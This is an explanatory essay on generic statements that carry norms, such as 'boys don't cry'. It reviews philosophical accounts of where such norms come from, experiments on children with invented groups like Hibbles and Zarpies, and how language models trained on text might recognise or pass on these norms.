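# How language models read and write generic statements that carry norms

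## What generics are and how they can carry a norm

"Boys are children" and "boys don't cry" have the same grammar. Each puts a plural noun before a predicate, without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call general statements like these generics. *Normative Generics and Social Kind Terms*, a philosophy paper, uses the pair to show that speakers do different things with such sentences. Someone who says "boys are children" is classifying boys. Someone who says "boys don't cry", typically to a boy who is crying, is telling him how to behave, and his crying doesn't prove the speaker wrong.

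Generics are common in everyday speech and writing, so they are also common in the text that developers use to build language models, the programs behind chatbots. Generics that describe a group and generics that carry a norm have the same grammatical form. Whether a model distinguishes them affects what it writes about boys, nurses or immigrants, and the advice it gives to people in those groups.

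### Why no percentage makes a generic true

A generic gives no information about how many members of a group have a property. "All of them" or "most of them" can answer the question "How many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives this test and also separates generics from statements about particular individuals. "Tigers are striped" is a generic, but the similar-looking "tigers are on the front lawn" is about particular tigers. Adding "usually" barely changes the meaning of the stripes sentence but badly distorts that of the lawn sentence. Replacing "tigers" with "animals" makes the stripes sentence false but leaves the lawn sentence true.

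A generic's truth doesn't depend on a fixed threshold of prevalence, the share of a kind's members that have a property. "Tigers are striped" is true despite a few albinos, which suggests a threshold of "nearly all". But "ducks lay eggs" is also true, and only mature female ducks lay them, so the threshold would have to be half or lower. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true when fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, so it would have to be close to zero. A threshold that low would also make "books are paperbacks" true, yet people reject that statement even though over 80% of books are paperbacks. The same problem arises with ducks alone. Every duck that lays eggs is female, so "ducks are female" holds of at least as many ducks as "ducks lay eggs", yet people accept only the second.

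Part of the explanation is that people also care how well a property picks out the kind. Psychologists call this cue validity: if an insect carries West Nile virus, how likely is it to be a mosquito? Ryu and colleagues measured both factors in 2022, and Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, restate the equation that fitted people's ratings of 64 generics which ascribe a feature to a kind:

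A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to +3, P is prevalence, from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity, from −3 to +3. Because of the last term, prevalence and cue validity partly substitute for each other. Ten more points of prevalence raise acceptability by 0.4 when C is 0, but by only 0.1 when C is at its maximum of 3. For a prevalence of 1 and a cue validity of 3, roughly the mosquito case, the equation gives about 1.7, a clear acceptance.

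However, the formula fails for "Books are paperbacks", which people tend to reject. With P at 80 and any cue validity from 0 upwards, the result lies between about 1.4 and 2.5, which predicts that people will accept the sentence. Prevalence and cue validity together account for 55% of the variation in people's ratings, so something else must explain cases like this one. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has suggested that it matters what the exceptions are like. A mosquito without the virus only lacks the virus, whereas a book that is not a paperback is a hardcover, and a person who accepted the generic would be overlooking the hardcovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her suggestion as needing more testing.

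Prevalence still strongly affects how people judge a generic when they know nothing else about the group. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, showed students how many members of two invented alien groups had some feature, and asked how justifiable a generic about one of the groups was. In the 175 students whose answers they analysed, prevalence within the group explained 66% of the variation. Prevalence relative to the other group made a small difference, and a dangerous feature made a generic more acceptable only when about half the group had it. The design somewhat favoured this result, because the numbers were on the screen and the two groups never differed by more than 20 percentage points. People also have background knowledge about mosquitoes and books that the students lacked about the invented groups.

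People will accept a generic about an unfamiliar animal when 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals have the property, but if they hear the generic first and then estimate the percentage, their estimates often approach 100%. A speaker can therefore assert a generic about a social group on little evidence and leave the listener believing that it applies to nearly the whole group. Many researchers have concluded that generics are especially effective at spreading stereotypes. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues are more doubtful in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*. In one experiment they review, sentences with "most" led children and adults to generalise about an invented group much as generics did.

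### When a generic carries a norm

The two English forms of generic that matter most here are the bare plural, a plural noun with no article ("boys don't cry"), and the indefinite singular ("a boy doesn't cry"). Neither form is a reliable sign of a generic. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) points out that no language has an expression that is only ever generic, and that listeners have to work from tense, context and even intonation. The two forms also aren't interchangeable. "Madrigals are popular" sounds normal, while "a madrigal is popular" sounds wrong unless the speaker has one particular madrigal in mind. The usual explanation is that the indefinite singular suits properties that seem essential to the kind, so "a madrigal is polyphonic" is fine.

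Some generics in both forms express norms. *Normative Generics and Social Kind Terms* defines a normative generic as one whose utterance expresses a norm involving the subject of the sentence and endorses that norm. Someone who says "a lady never curses" conveys that ladies should not curse and that the speaker approves of the rule. The definition concerns utterances on particular occasions because the words alone often don't settle whether the speaker is expressing a norm. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2014) observes in *The Normal, the Natural and the Good* that a speaker could use "boys don't cry" or "librarians are punctilious" to report a statistical regularity, describe the nature of the group or prescribe how its members should be. The word "normal" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean either common or as things should be.

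Normative generics are the extreme case of the prevalence puzzle, since they can hold even when prevalence is zero. Leslie (2015), in *Hillary Clinton Is the Only Man in the Obama Administration*, notes that discovering that boys cry as much as girls would not refute "boys don't cry" in its normative sense. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" became a slogan because friends were letting friends drive drunk. Leslie argues that even if scientists routinely faked their data, a person could correctly say that scientists care about the truth, and add that there were no real scientists left. Philosophers disagree about whether such a norm is part of what the words mean or something the speaker implies by using them. Felka, in *‘Boys Don’t Cry’*, asks whether the sentence is ambiguous at all.

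They also disagree about the examples. *Normative Generics and Social Kind Terms* claims that English speakers struggle to hear "a boy doesn't cry" as a norm, but have no trouble with "a real boy doesn't cry" or "a gentleman opens doors for ladies". Leslie hears "a boy doesn't cry" as normative and thinks it has no descriptive reading. Because specialists disagree about this sentence, a test of language models cannot simply treat one grammatical form as the normative one and score the answers accordingly.

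"Boys should not cry" expresses, and may endorse, the same norm as the normative generic "boys don't cry", but it does so openly by using the word "should". That word may make a large difference to a language model. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models rely heavily on expressions like "should" when judging whether something is an obligation, so they can mistake reasonable advice about carrying an umbrella for a duty. A model that relies on such words could miss the norm in "boys don't cry" altogether, because the sentence contains none, though the bias does not by itself show that models do miss it.

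The other similar case is a report that a norm exists. "Women are expected to want children" is a generic about a norm, but a speaker can use it to complain about that norm. The philosopher Katherine Ritchie defends sentences like this as good tools for describing structural injustice. The sentence meets the first condition because it brings a norm into the conversation, but it fails the second because nobody has endorsed the norm. Without "are expected to", it becomes "women want children", which could be a claim about survey results or a way to nudge a childless relative towards having children.

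This double use creates a problem for studies that measure how people or machines judge generics by asking whether each sentence is true. Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026), in *Why boys cry and don't cry*, argue that people who read a generic normatively decide whether to endorse it, and that this decision can pass for a judgment of truth. An answer of "false" to "boys don't cry" might mean that boys do cry or that the rule is a bad one. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, describe normative generics as less common than descriptive ones in talk about social groups, though equally important. A model that read every generic as a description would therefore be right most of the time, and its average score on an ordinary sample of sentences would barely show the failure.

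### Language models and surprisal

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of Italy?", it may well produce another quiz question, because one tends to follow another in its training text, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. It also reproduces the patterns of that text indiscriminately, including falsehoods and abuse, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate good responses to instructions, then usually train it on people's preferences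 between answers, often using a second model that predicts those preferences. Many add reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers to, for example, mathematics problems and rewards the correct ones. The developers of a few open models, including OLMo 2 7B, have released the versions from each stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these versions to follow changes step by step.

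Because a model assigns probabilities, researchers can study it without asking it anything. Surprisal measures how improbable a word is for the model, given the words before it:

surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, use surprisal to find which quantity word best suits a generic. For "tigers have stripes", they compute the surprisal of "stripes" after "all tigers have", "most tigers have", "some tigers have" and plain "tigers have", and treat the version with the lowest surprisal as the best fit. If the property spans several tokens, they average the surprisal over them. They avoid asking direct questions because this requires a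 model trained to follow instructions, and its training as an assistant may have skewed its representation of how people use language.

Surprisal is limited as evidence about norms. A low surprisal for "cry" after "boys don't" shows that the model has learned that people write the phrase, but it could have learned this equally well from parents repeating the rule or from essays attacking it.

### Recognising, inferring and passing on

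One question about models is whether they recognise the norm in a generic. If a father tells his crying son that "boys don't cry", a model that recognises the norm could identify the remark as disapproval of the crying rather than a report of a statistic. This requires comprehension, which a model can have without sharing the father's view.

Whether a model infers a norm from a mere regularity is a separate issue, and it need not involve a generic. Suppose a model learns that everyone in an office answers e-mail at midnight and concludes that a new employee ought to do the same. The model has supplied a norm that nobody stated. Such an inference from "is" to "ought" is not always a mistake. A visitor who learns that Americans drive on the right has an excellent reason to do so too. It would be worrying, though, if a model treated the office's e-mail habit as an equally good reason for the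 new employee to answer e-mail at midnight.

Testing whether a model recognises the norm does not show whether it will pass the norm on when asked for a bedtime story or for advice about a tearful son. It could repeat the norm without recognising it, simply because its training text contains many stories about brave boys who hold back their tears. It could also recognise the norm and leave it out.

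Results from models give some reason to expect such gaps. Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models how striking or dangerous various properties were, and every model gave the highest ratings to properties like the one in "mosquitoes carry malaria." Yet strikingness had almost no influence on which generics most of the models accepted, so they had information they did not use, at least in that task, which tested strikingness rather than norms. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) can reveal a similar mismatch because it gives a model a dilemma about reporting someone and asks whether reporting is right, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. Post-training could also create a gap. Preference training rewards a model for what it writes, so it might teach a model to stop telling boys not to cry without changing how readily it turns regularities into rules.

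## Philosophical accounts of where the norm comes from

When a mother tells her crying son that "boys don't cry", he understands that he should stop. Nothing in the sentence means "should", so philosophers disagree about where the norm comes from. Some think the word "boys" has a second sense. Others think the son infers the norm from her saying this to him while he was crying. Some accounts also attribute the norm partly to the grammar of the generic. The disagreement matters for language models because a program that learns from text has better access to some of these sources than to others.

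### A second sense of "boy"

Leslie begins with a remark an acquaintance made to her in 2010, that "Hillary Clinton is the only man in the Obama administration". The acquaintance knew which members of the administration were men, but was insulting them as weak by using "man" to mean anyone who took charge and was assertive. Leslie thinks that "boys don't cry" uses "boys" in a similar way.

Her explanation relies on dual character concepts, which Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described in 2013. These concepts have two separate criteria for membership, one descriptive and the other based on living up to an ideal. One of their examples is a physics professor who writes out equations all day but clings to her theory against all the evidence. People naturally say that she is a scientist in one sense, but that ultimately she isn't one. They also accept the reverse about someone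 with no scientific training who always revises her beliefs when the evidence changes. "Bus driver" and "bartender" don't normally have this second sense. Being a true scientist is therefore different from being a good one, since a good bartender must be a bartender but a true scientist need not be a scientist by profession.

Leslie concludes that words like "scientist", "man" and "boy" are polysemous, meaning that each has several related senses. "Sodium" is also polysemous. "Sodium is toxic" is true of the metal and "sodium is not toxic" is true of the ions in table salt, and explaining why both can be true requires no special grammar. Similarly, a speaker can accept both "boys cry", which is about boys in the ordinary sense, and "boys don't cry", which is about those who exemplify the ideals of boyhood.

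Many nouns have no such ideal sense, which Leslie explains by tracing the ideal to a social role. A word has both senses when people associate the group with a main role that a non-member could fill and a member could fail to fill. Second cousins have no such role. Orthopaedic surgeons have one, but filling it is almost the same as being an orthopaedic surgeon, so "true orthopaedic surgeon" sounds odd. Most people think that biology determines who is a boy, and many also think that boys will grow up to be protectors and leaders. If they believe that stoicism is important for that role, they will believe that ideal boys don't cry. The role also limits what can belong to the ideal. "True philosophers like hot dogs" sounds confused because liking hot dogs has nothing to do with the role of philosophers.

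Keiser points out in *Dual Character Concept Terms* that both of Leslie's readings of "boys don't cry" are descriptive. One describes ordinary boys and the other describes ideal boys. Neither means "boys ought not to cry", and the urging comes from the act of saying the sentence. Leslie connects the description to the urging with the principle that a member of a social group that has a role is under some obligation, which other considerations can outweigh, to fill that role well. The son is a boy and ideal boys don't cry, so he should stop. The same remark doesn't have this force for his sister, because she isn't a boy.

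This also explains why the norm is hard to argue with. A parent who objects that "real men are in touch with their emotions" rejects the rule about crying but accepts that there is an ideal for males as such. Leslie thinks questioning this assumption requires an awkward digression that isn't possible in most conversations.

### Objections to the second sense

Felka objects that the mother's remark can have force even if everyone present knows that the child doesn't want to be a boy, let alone an ideal one. A fact about ideal boys would give such a child no reason to do anything. Leslie's principle answers this objection because it bases the obligation on being a boy, not on wanting to be one. But the child would have to accept that principle, and a child with no interest in being a boy may well not.

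Felka's other objection is that the same effect occurs where no noun has an ideal sense. "Bishops move diagonally" can state a rule of chess. A boss can tell a designer to redo her proposal for a sparse interior by saying "family homes are warm and cosy". Leslie can extend her account to bishops, which have a role in the game, and perhaps to homes, but much less easily to "none of the other boys is crying". A mother can use that sentence to get her son to stop crying, but she is plainly talking about the actual boys in the room.

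Keiser replies that the claim about two senses was meant to cover only certain nouns, not every normative generic. Keiser discusses an example from the philosopher Samia Hesni, in which a carer tells a toddler with a stone in its mouth that "rocks aren't breakfast". There are no ideal rocks, and Keiser accepts that the carer simply implies the norm. This saves the claim about nouns, but if a conversation can produce a norm without an ideal sense, "boys don't cry" might not need one either.

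Keiser therefore turns to evidence unrelated to generics from Spanish and French, where speakers can leave out the article before many nouns for occupations and social groups. "Ramona es portera" says that Ramona works as a doorwoman. "Ramona es una portera", with the article, can be an insult that calls her a gossip. In French, "Tom est un vrai professeur" ("Tom is a real teacher") becomes ungrammatical without "un". Keiser argues that it would be strange for the ideal sense to depend on an article if listeners only worked that sense out on the spot. There is a hint of the same thing in English, where "John the physicist is a scientist and so is Mark the plumber" sounds odd because "scientist" has to mean two things at once. This is good evidence that some nouns have two senses, but it doesn't show that the second sense makes "boys don't cry" normative.

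Lemeire makes this point in *Philosophers care about the truth*, while accepting that "man" and "philosopher" express dual character concepts and that the words sometimes refer to people who fill the role. "All men are tough" contains the same noun as "men are tough", but it has no normative reading unless the speaker stresses "men". "Most philosophers care about the truth" has no normative reading either. If the second sense were always available in the noun, it should also be available after "all" and "most". Leslie concedes in a footnote that her gloss does not explain why "most boys don't cry" is so hard to hear as a norm.

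Lemeire's own explanation is that a generic states part of what makes a category a kind, and that this depends on why people are using the category. "Philosophers care about the truth" describes what philosophers tend to be like if the category is a profession, but states what their role requires if the category is a social role. Lemeire gives the example of a conservative father who complains at dinner that most men nowadays are weak, and adds that "men are tough". The next day a teacher asks the son what properties men tend to have, and he answers, "My dad said that men are tough." The son repeats the words exactly but misreports his father, who meant what men should be like, not what they tend to be like. On this account, "boys don't cry" is false if boys are a biological category, and states a requirement if they are the holders of a social role.

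Keiser answers that one sense of a word can be easier to hear than the other, and that the ordinary sense usually dominates. This would explain why people hear "all men are tough" as a description, but not why "men are tough", which uses the same noun, so readily allows the normative reading. As Keiser notes, the two views are compatible, because Lemeire doesn't deny that the nouns have two senses. The most plausible combination is that the noun has a sense that includes the ideal, and the generic form makes that sense easy to hear.

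### A norm that the speaker implies

An implicature is something a speaker conveys beyond what the sentence literally says, and listeners work it out by asking why the speaker would say such a thing. Haslanger borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a professor writes a reference for a student and mostly praises his handwriting. The professor has said nothing bad about the student, but the reader concludes that the professor thinks little of him as a philosopher.

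Haslanger thinks that the norm in "boys don't cry" is an implicature. On her view, the sentence itself may state only a regularity, and the norm comes from two assumptions that people usually bring to a conversation. The first is that meaningful regularities result from the natures of things, and the second is that things ought to express their natures and will do so in normal circumstances. Suppose a coach shouts "Stop it! Boys don't cry" at an injured child. The coach has asserted a regularity, and given the first assumption, it follows that not crying is part of what it is to be a boy. The second assumption then implies that boys ought not to cry, and that there is something wrong with a boy who does, or with what has happened to him.

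The conclusion can then become part of the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted. This usually happens without anyone noticing. If someone declines lunch by saying "Sorry, I have to pick up my daughter from work", everyone will then assume that she has a daughter with a job, though she didn't say so directly, unless somebody objects ("Isn't she twelve?"). If nobody objects to the coach, the conversation continues on the assumption that boys are stoical by nature. An objection may not help much, because a speaker can disown what he only implied. Haslanger imagines a head of department who says of a new colleague that "she has never missed a class because of her baby". When someone protests that she works harder than anyone, he can reply that he never denied it.

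The implicature also depends on what the speaker is trying to do. "Dogs don't eat pine cones" is just useful information for someone choosing Christmas decorations before a puppy comes to stay. The same sentence can imply something about the nature of dogs when someone uses it to explain why a stray in a pine forest is starving. According to Haslanger, a generic carries these implications when the conversation calls for an explanation. She doesn't specify when a conversation calls for one, which matters here because nobody asked the coach to explain anything.

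Felka's simpler proposal avoids this problem. People expect each other's remarks to be relevant. If the mother were only reporting what boys in general do, her remark would be irrelevant to a child in tears. The son assumes she has a reason for saying it and concludes that he should behave as boys in general do. The same reasoning works for "none of the other boys is crying" and for statements about one person. When a farmer says of his eldest son, who wants to leave, "He takes care of the farm", the family understands the son has to stay. Felka thinks generics about social groups produce norms so often simply because most rules are rules for groups of people.

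Leslie anticipated such accounts and gave several arguments against them. One is that listeners look for a hidden meaning when the literal one is obviously false or too obvious to be worth saying, and the literal meaning of a normative generic is usually neither. For example, whether women put family before career is a complicated sociological question, yet people easily hear "a woman puts family before career" as a rebuke. Felka replies that listeners also look for a hidden meaning when the literal one is reasonable but irrelevant.

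Leslie also argues against treating the norm as an implicature because small children seem to understand "boys don't cry" but are poor at implicatures. In Ira Noveck's 2001 experiment, 89% of eight-year-olds accepted "some giraffes have long necks", compared with 41% of adults, many of whom presumably objected that all giraffes do. Felka doubts that this result applies, because the giraffe sentence tests whether children notice that a speaker could have said something stronger, while a son whose mother tells him "boys don't cry" only has to notice that her remark would otherwise be irrelevant. In a study by Gennaro Chierchia and colleagues, 15 children who heard a weaker and a stronger description of the same story almost always chose the stronger one, as adults did. Children may therefore be able to draw implicatures but fail to think of the alternative sentence. When Leslie wrote, nobody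 had tested whether preschool children understand normative generics, so her premise that they do was a guess.

Leslie's best argument concerns generics that nobody is asserting. In one example, Fred thinks that a researcher accused of faking his data was not a scientist, and someone explains this by saying that, according to Fred, "scientists put truth above personal advancement". The generic has its normative meaning inside a report of what Fred believes. The speaker isn't urging anyone to do anything, so a listener has no puzzling remark to make sense of. Felka doesn't discuss these cases, but part of the account would cover them. To deal with speakers who know that boys cry, Felka suggests that "boys" can come with an unpronounced "real", so that the mother is talking about real boys and implies that her son should be like them. An unpronounced "real" would also make sense of Fred's belief.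 Felka thinks this assumes less than a second sense of "boy" would, since English already has the word "real". However, it concedes a good deal to Leslie, because the ideal is again part of what the sentence says.

Haslanger argues against Leslie's account. The injured child's parent could answer the coach with "No, boys do cry!", which seems to contradict him. On Leslie's account it doesn't, because the coach was talking about ideal boys and the parent is talking about ordinary ones. The parent doesn't want to claim that ideal boys cry either, since the parent may reject the idea of an ideal for boys. Haslanger concludes that the parent is denying the regularity on which the coach's norm depends.

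This description fits a coach who believes that boys rarely cry. But a coach who is told that many boys cry might answer, "I know they do, and they should stop." Haslanger could say that he still believes boys have a nature that many of them fail to express, because she allows that natures can go unrealised when conditions are bad. But then pointing to boys who cry doesn't refute him, and her argument against Leslie loses much of its strength.

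### A proposal about how to use the word

Samia Hesni, in *Normative Generics and Social Kind Terms*, argues that bare plurals ("boys don't cry") and indefinite singulars ("a boy doesn't cry") carry different kinds of norm. She builds on Krifka's *Definitional Generics*, which distinguishes descriptive generics, which are about the world, from definitional ones, which are about how to use a word. Bare plurals can be either, but indefinite singulars are definitional. This is why "a madrigal is polyphonic" is acceptable and "a madrigal is popular" is not, since popularity is not part of the definition of a madrigal.

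Krifka makes this precise by splitting the common ground into two sets. W contains the possible worlds that the speakers haven't ruled out, and I contains the interpretations of their words that they still allow. Accepting a descriptive generic removes worlds from W. Accepting a sentence S as definitional leaves W alone and shrinks I to

I′ = { i in I : S, interpreted according to i, is true in every world in W }

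Suppose the speakers allow two interpretations of "boy", one that covers all young males and one that covers only those who don't cry. If they accept "a boy doesn't cry" as definitional, only the narrower interpretation remains. Young males who cry then no longer count as boys, even though none of them has stopped crying.

Hesni adapts this to norms. In her view, someone who uses "boys don't cry" normatively asserts that boys ought not to cry, while someone who says "a boy doesn't cry" proposes that people stop using the word "boy" for anyone who does. Unlike Krifka, she denies that bare plurals can make proposals about usage. She also treats the property as a condition for counting as a member of the kind, which is weaker than a definition, because "a pig has lungs" is a good generic although lungs are hardly part of the definition of "pig".

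Hesni's evidence is a set of contrasts between similar sentences. "A boy doesn't cry" sounds odd, but "a real boy doesn't cry" sounds natural. "Girls are tough" works as encouragement for a niece who has scraped her knee, while "a girl is tough" sounds strange to Hesni. Almost anything becomes acceptable with the right adjective, even "a real man rides a moped". Her explanation is that people largely agree on who is a boy, at least as far as crying is concerned, which leaves little room for a proposal, whereas they can dispute who counts as a real boy or a gentleman. This also fits how people disqualify each other. "He's not a gentleman, he doesn't hold doors open!" is a normal complaint, but "He's not a boy, he cries!" is peculiar.

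Disagreements about who counts as a real boy look like disagreements about the word "boy". Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell (2023) call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation if the speakers are implicitly arguing about what a word should mean, and they argue that some disputes over generics are of this kind. Hesni thinks this makes the singular more hurtful than the plural. A mother who tells her daughter, a philosopher, that "women stay home and raise families" is telling her what to do. If the mother says "a woman stays home and raises a family", she is also telling her daughter what it takes to count as a woman.

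The contrasts are Hesni's own judgments, and Leslie, who does hear the norm in "a boy doesn't cry", explains the singular differently. She thinks it suits properties that are characteristic of a kind, and not crying is characteristic of the ideal boy. Hesni replies that the sentence sounds better if the speaker stresses "boy", and that stress is often a sign that people are talking about words, as in "we don't *like* coffee, we *love* it". The reply is reasonable, but it makes her theory harder to test, because a sentence counts in the theory's favour whether it sounds odd or sounds fine with the right stress.

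Felka's objection to Krifka also applies to Hesni. A speaker can use "a tiger lives outdoors" to tell someone to move a tiger out of a flat, yet the speaker doesn't think that a tiger in a flat is no longer a tiger. Hesni allows that some indefinite singulars may make no proposal about usage, though she expects them to be rare. She also argues that the singular entails the plural, so a speaker can use "a real girl is tough" to get a niece to be tough because it entails "real girls are tough".

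### What a teacher does

*In What Sense are Generics Normative?* (Knobe 2024) gives a reason to doubt that "boys don't cry" simply means that boys ought not to cry. If it did, a generic should be able to express any "ought" about any group. Someone who sees a teacher humiliate a pupil could say "That's not what a teacher does" and add "A teacher tries to help her students". But if the same person finds the teacher listening to Coldplay and believes that teachers should have better taste, "A teacher has good taste in music" doesn't express that belief. Knobe's explanation is that helping students follows from the characteristic ideals of being a teacher and having good taste in music doesn't, even for someone who thinks that teachers should have it.

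Knobe and James Kirkpatrick argue that sentences about situations are normative in the same way. "That's not how you behave at a Jewish wedding" means more than "you should behave differently". A guest might do best to ignore the ceremony and think about a profound philosophical question, but nobody could call that "what you do at a Jewish wedding". By the same reasoning, a father who tells his crying son "that's not what a boy does" appeals to an ideal of boyhood. He would need other words if he merely thought this child would be better off not crying.

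Knobe's example uses the indefinite singular, so it doesn't directly contradict Hesni's account of bare plurals. Leslie gives a similar example with a bare plural. Third-year philosophy students at Princeton had to finish their coursework by December, but it would be odd to rebuke a slow student with "third-year Princeton philosophy graduate students complete their coursework by December". There is a rule, but the generic doesn't express it. Keiser reports an opposing case from Hesni. A manager who catches a pharmacist filling his own prescription can say "pharmacists don't fill their own prescriptions", although "pharmacist" isn't a standard dual character concept. Keiser suggests that listeners can construct an ideal for pharmacists on the spot. Perhaps they can, but then the account needs to explain why they don't construct one for the Princeton students.

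Knobe admits that he does not know what characteristic ideals are. It is also unclear whether they vary with people's values. Two people who disagree about education might have different ideals of a teacher. But a pacifist and a warmonger might agree on the ideals of a soldier and disagree only about whether those ideals are worth anything. If the pacifist's case is typical, people can recognise the ideal in a generic without endorsing it.

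### What a reader could learn from text alone

These philosophers were explaining how people use generics. What follows for a program that learns only from text is an inference from their accounts.

Leslie's account is the most favourable for a language model, because a model can learn the senses of a word from how people use it. Text contains phrases such as "be a man", "twice the man you are" and "you call yourself a scientist?", but few similar phrases about second cousins. A model that had learned this pattern should find norms more readily in generics about boys, friends and scientists than in generics about second cousins. It would also need Leslie's principle that members of a group should fill its role, because without that principle a sentence about ideal boys only describes them.

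If the norm is an implicature, the reader can't infer it from the sentence alone, but must also know that a child is crying and that the speaker wants him to stop. Novels and transcripts often provide this context, so a model could learn from them how people use such sentences. A test that presents "boys don't cry" in isolation removes the information that Felka's listener uses. A model that responds to such a test with a description has not necessarily missed anything, and a fairer test would include the scene.

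Haslanger's version has a more worrying implication because her two assumptions also work without generics, as when people treat the belief that homosexuality is uncommon as evidence that it is wrong. Writers rarely state the assumptions, but much text makes sense only to a reader who shares them, so a model could pick them up while learning to predict that text. If it did, it would turn regularities into norms quite generally, and removing generics from what it reads or writes would not prevent this.

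On Hesni's account, a model that had learned the distinction between the two grammatical forms would read "ladies never curse" as a rule of conduct and "a lady never curses" as a condition on who gets to be called a lady. Lemeire's examples imply that the norm should fade when "all" or "most" is put in front of "men". Hesni and Lemeire both allow that stressing a word can bring back a missing reading. Ordinary writing seldom marks stress, so a model that has only read these sentences has less to go on than a child who hears them.

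## Experiments on people: from what a group does to what its members should do

When a mother tells her crying son that "boys don't cry", he can tell that she wants him to stop. Psychologists have tested how much people still treat a group's behavior as a norm when no speaker has such an obvious wish. They tell people about a made-up group with some harmless habit, then ask what they think of a member who does something else.

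### Hibbles and Glerks

The best-known groups of this kind are the Hibbles and the Glerks, which Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) introduced to children aged 4 to 13 and to adults in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*. The two groups had contrasting habits with no moral significance, such as eating different kinds of berries. Participants then judged individuals who followed either their own group's habit or the other group's. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries, even though this harmed nobody and broke no stated rule. Older children disapproved less than younger ones.

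The disapproval appeared whether the two groups were competing or cooperating, so rivalry doesn't explain it. Departing from a habit didn't have the same effect when the habit belonged to one individual rather than the group.

That last result seems to clash with *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, in which three-year-olds watched an adult who gave no sign, in words or behaviour, of following a rule. The children inferred a rule anyway and objected when somebody else "broke" it. The two findings are compatible if the two groups of children were learning different things. The three-year-olds treated their rule as binding on everyone, as if they had seen how a thing is done, whereas one Hibble's taste in berries gives a child no reason to expect the same of anyone else.

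The Hibble experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of seeing what a group does from the effect of hearing a generic about it. The groups had names, and a shared name already suggests that some individuals belong together. In another paper the same year, the same three researchers found that the presence of the group, the label and generic statements all influence whether children treat a group's habit as a rule. The original result therefore shows that children go from what a group does to what its members should do, but not that they would do so after silently watching some unnamed people eat berries.

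In *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally*, children aged 4 to 13 and adults aged 18 to 40 from mainland China judged Hibbles and Glerks who differed from their group, for example by listening to different music. Like American children, the Chinese children disapproved of nonconformity, and their disapproval fell with age. However, the youngest, aged 4 to 6, were harsher than American children of that age, and Chinese adults still rated nonconformity more negatively than conformity, which American adults did not. Chinese participants of all ages were also more likely to justify their disapproval by appealing to norms. American adults may therefore have learned their tolerance partly from their culture, rather than simply outgrowing a childhood mistake.

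The tendency may not be a mistake. One of the researchers argues in BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature* that it helps groups function and pass their practices on to the next generation. The article also says that children are often too sensitive to group norms, at the expense of individuality.

### Animals that do the wrong thing

In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, Foster-Hanson and colleagues tested 747 participants, who were adults and children aged 4 to 9. The children said it was wrong for a member of an invented animal kind to behave in a way that was atypical of the kind, just as they did for members of invented social groups. A concern for loyalty or fitting in would not explain an objection to an unusual animal, so children's disapproval of a nonconforming Hibble comes at least partly from a general way of thinking about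 categories.

How strongly people made these judgments depended on whether they saw the pictured individuals as representative of a coherent category. It isn't enough for a property to be common. Many dogs wear collars, but neither young children nor adults think there is something wrong with a dog that doesn't, whereas they do think so of a dog that doesn't bark. People seem to also need to believe that the property has something to do with being that kind of thing. The sentence "Hibbles eat these berries" suggests this much more strongly than a picture of three Hibbles eating berries, which is one reason to expect the wording to matter.

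### What generic wording adds

The cleanest evidence about wording comes from another invented group, the Zarpies. In experiments that Rhodes and colleagues review, children looked through a 16-page picture book that showed one Zarpie per page, each with a different unusual trait. Some children heard "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Both groups saw the same pictures, so any difference in their later beliefs came from the wording.

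The researchers were measuring essentialism, which consists mainly of the beliefs that a group is a natural kind with sharp boundaries and that something its members share inside them, such as blood or genes, makes them what they are. Children who had heard generics were more likely to think that Zarpies are born with these traits and will develop them wherever they grow up, and that an individual Zarpie couldn't be different. The effect also occurred in adults and lasted at least several days. It begins to appear at about two and a half to three years of age.

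In one variation, the child heard one speaker say "Zarpies have striped hair" and another disagree. Some children heard the second speaker reply "No they don't!", and so learned nothing definite about Zarpies' hair. Others heard "No, *this* Zarpie has striped hair", so the speakers agreed about the stripes and disagreed only about whether to generalise. Children became more essentialist about Zarpies after hearing "No they don't!" than after hearing the other reply. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that a generic conveys that the group is a real kind, separately from the property it attributes to the group, and can do so even when that property is disputed.

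Their findings suggest that adults can encourage essentialist views even when they use generics to argue against them. Children who heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint stripes in it came to see Zarpies as a more coherent group, with more innate features, than children who heard the same explanation about "this Zarpie". Conversations at home show a similar pattern. Parents who use more generics about gender have children with more essentialist views of it, even when the researchers count only generics that contradict stereotypes, such as "girls play football". How often parents used gender labels overall made no difference, and specific statements like "this girl plays football" were associated with less essentialism.

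The data on parents are correlational, and parents who hold essentialist beliefs also produce more generics, so some children may pick up the beliefs in other ways. But the finding about painted stripes comes from an experiment in which the wording caused the effect.

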